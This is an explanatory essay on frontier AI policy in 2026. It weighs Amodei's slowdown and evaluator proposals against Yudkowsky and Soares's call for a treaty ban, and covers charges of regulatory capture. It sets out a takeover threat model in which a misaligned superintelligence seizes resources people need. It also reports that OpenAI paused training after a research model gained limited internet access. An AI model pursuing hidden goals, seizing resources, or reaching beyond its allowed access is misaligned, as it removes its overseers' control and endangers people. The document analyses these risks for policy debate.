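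"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not depend on a belief that AGI was near. It argued that nobody understood GPT-4 and that labs were racing to build something stronger, which was reason enough to stop for six months. It also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a powerful system was safe before building it, whereas Amodei's 2026 scheme lets a lab keep training until an evaluator or an agency finds a problem. Altman and Brockman's requirement to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold is closer to the 2023 letter than to anything OpenAI was prepared to accept that year.

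Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence could come soon but say nobody can predict when, and their argument would be the same if it were decades away.

They start from how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model scores well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they can't interpret the resulting numbers. A system trained this way may pursue goals that resemble the intended ones only during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with goals even somewhat different from ours would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and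 would be able to take them. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, but in this case nobody would survive the first failure.

The table sets their position beside Amodei's on each premise of the argument for building AGI.

| Premise | Amodei, autumn 2026 | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive within a few years | Yes, and AI is already speeding up its own development | Possibly, but nobody can know the date |
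| Nobody can stop it | Nobody can stop it, but labs and governments can slow it down | Governments can stop it by treaty |
| Whoever is at the front has outsized influence | Yes, so authoritarian states must not get there first | No, because nobody could control a superintelligence |
| We are more careful than the others | Yes, but outsiders and the law should check | No lab can be careful enough with today's methods |
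| Our joining adds little to the danger | Being ahead speeds up the field, but a good example is worth it | Each lab brings the disaster closer |

Nearly all of these disagreements come from a disagreement over whether a careful developer could make a superintelligence safe by taking a year or two longer. Suppose that two years of extra work would halve the danger. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25% would then fall to between 5 and 12.5%. Many people would still find that horrifying, but he could weigh it against cures for most diseases. In his comments on the July letter, Soares described experts as split between those who put the risk of AI destroying civilization at 2 to 20% and those who put it above 90%. Halving a 90% risk leaves 45%, which no cure would justify, so a delay that is a sensible precaution for the first group can be nearly useless for the second.

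The percentages reflect a disagreement about what current models can teach us. Amodei thinks researchers can learn from these models' misbehavior and apply the lessons to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model too weak to take over can't show what a model strong enough to do so would choose. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter came close to agreeing with them, writing, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." He wanted the option of a slowdown, not a ban. Gradual progress strengthens Amodei's case, because lessons should carry over better between similar models, while recursive self-improvement weakens it by making the steps between models larger. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so for now Amodei's belief in safe AI is a forecast about research that nobody has done.

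If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, racing China to build superintelligence makes no sense even for a country that cares only about itself. Building it would kill everyone even if the rival held back, and if the rival builds it, everyone dies regardless of what the country does. Holding back is never the worse choice, so there is no prisoner's dilemma for governments that accept this premise. But an official who puts the danger at 20% and fears Chinese domination still has a reason to race, so the plan depends on persuading the US and Chinese governments.

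Their treaty would put all powerful AI chips in monitored data centers and forbid research that makes training more efficient. They suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, and they accept that countries might have to bomb a data center that broke the rules. Amodei calls stopping infeasible, and a treaty this strict would be very hard to get, but his own global step also requires China's consent and a way to check compliance. A ban may be easier to check than an agreed pace of development, because inspectors would need to confirm that no large training run was under way. To check a pace, everyone would have to agree on how capable each model is, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how to measure that.

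Soares also went through the July letter clause by clause. He welcomed its warning about runaway progress but thought the rest was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by saying it could lead to better commutes. He doubted that security measures or oversight would help once machines were improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. People who wanted a ban saw the letter as a first step at best, while some signatories hoped no further steps would be needed.

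### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. He notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei would delay the sale if he were worried enough. Altman had just told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise any that hinder the company. That expectation is reasonable, because in February Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if competitors continued.

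Whether a slowdown helps the leading lab depends on how it works. Suppose one lab is six months ahead. If every lab has to wait 90 days between models, the leader stays about six months ahead, with less risk that someone will overtake it. If an agency blocks any model that reaches a dangerous level of capability without enough safeguards, the leader reaches that level first and has to wait while its rivals catch up. In November, Amodei preferred capability thresholds, the method that should set a leader back more. Thresholds would still suit Anthropic if it also led in safeguards or helped write the standards.

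Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more practical. Banks accept on-site supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill have no such power. Evaluators also need to understand the models as well as the lab's own staff, who may earn $400,000 a year at entry level. If they earn much less, they will be tempted to apply for jobs at the lab, and if the AI industry pays them the same, they aren't independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

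METR took no payment from Anthropic and published a finding about which the company had been more cautious in public, which counts against the Enron comparison. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. Amodei's November proposal addresses part of the criticism by calling for legally required evaluators, modeled on bank supervision, but it doesn't yet specify who would pay them.

Critics on the left and the right don't trust the labs to write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks AI needs regulation but that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

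### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that the fixed costs of complying would weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, they would take 0.05% of the $100 billion in combined annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July, but half the revenue of a startup with $100 million in sales. Sacks also says the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customize for their own use.

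Most startups could never afford to train a frontier model, so a law that covers only the largest models would not apply to them. Amodei's June proposal required tests only above a certain amount of computing power. Powerful models that anyone can download and modify are harder to regulate. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these models because users can remove their safeguards. Exempting modified copies would avoid the costs Sacks describes but leave some of the danger unregulated.

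In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) responds to suspicions about the motives of those who signed the July letter. He signed it because he agreed with it, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote. This is good evidence about O'Callahan's acquaintances, but sincere people can still support a rule that enriches their employer. Economists who worry about regulatory capture look at who gains from a rule, whatever its supporters intended.

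### Restraint that binds only the willing

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal was another attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season trick. But a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down, and would lose its position by slowing alone, behaves just like a cynical lab until the others slow down too. Refusing the dare therefore proves little about a lab's motives, though accepting it would be some evidence of sincerity.

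Both companies have since accepted it in part. Anthropic has brought in evaluators, in addition to its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, though its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes this as a response to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The companies gave something up by delaying, but the delays are short, and each company chose its own and can end them at will. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three labs achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

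Labs can't easily make a common rule themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved. A voluntary agreement also doesn't bind labs that decline to sign, and the lab least concerned about safety is the most likely to decline. Amodei concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

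Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Democrats take control of Congress in January and Senate Democrats are preparing a bill, but it would still need the president's signature, as Parekh points out. State laws don't need it, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave the states free to go further in most areas. But a state can't bind a lab in China, and Amodei thinks American labs can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.
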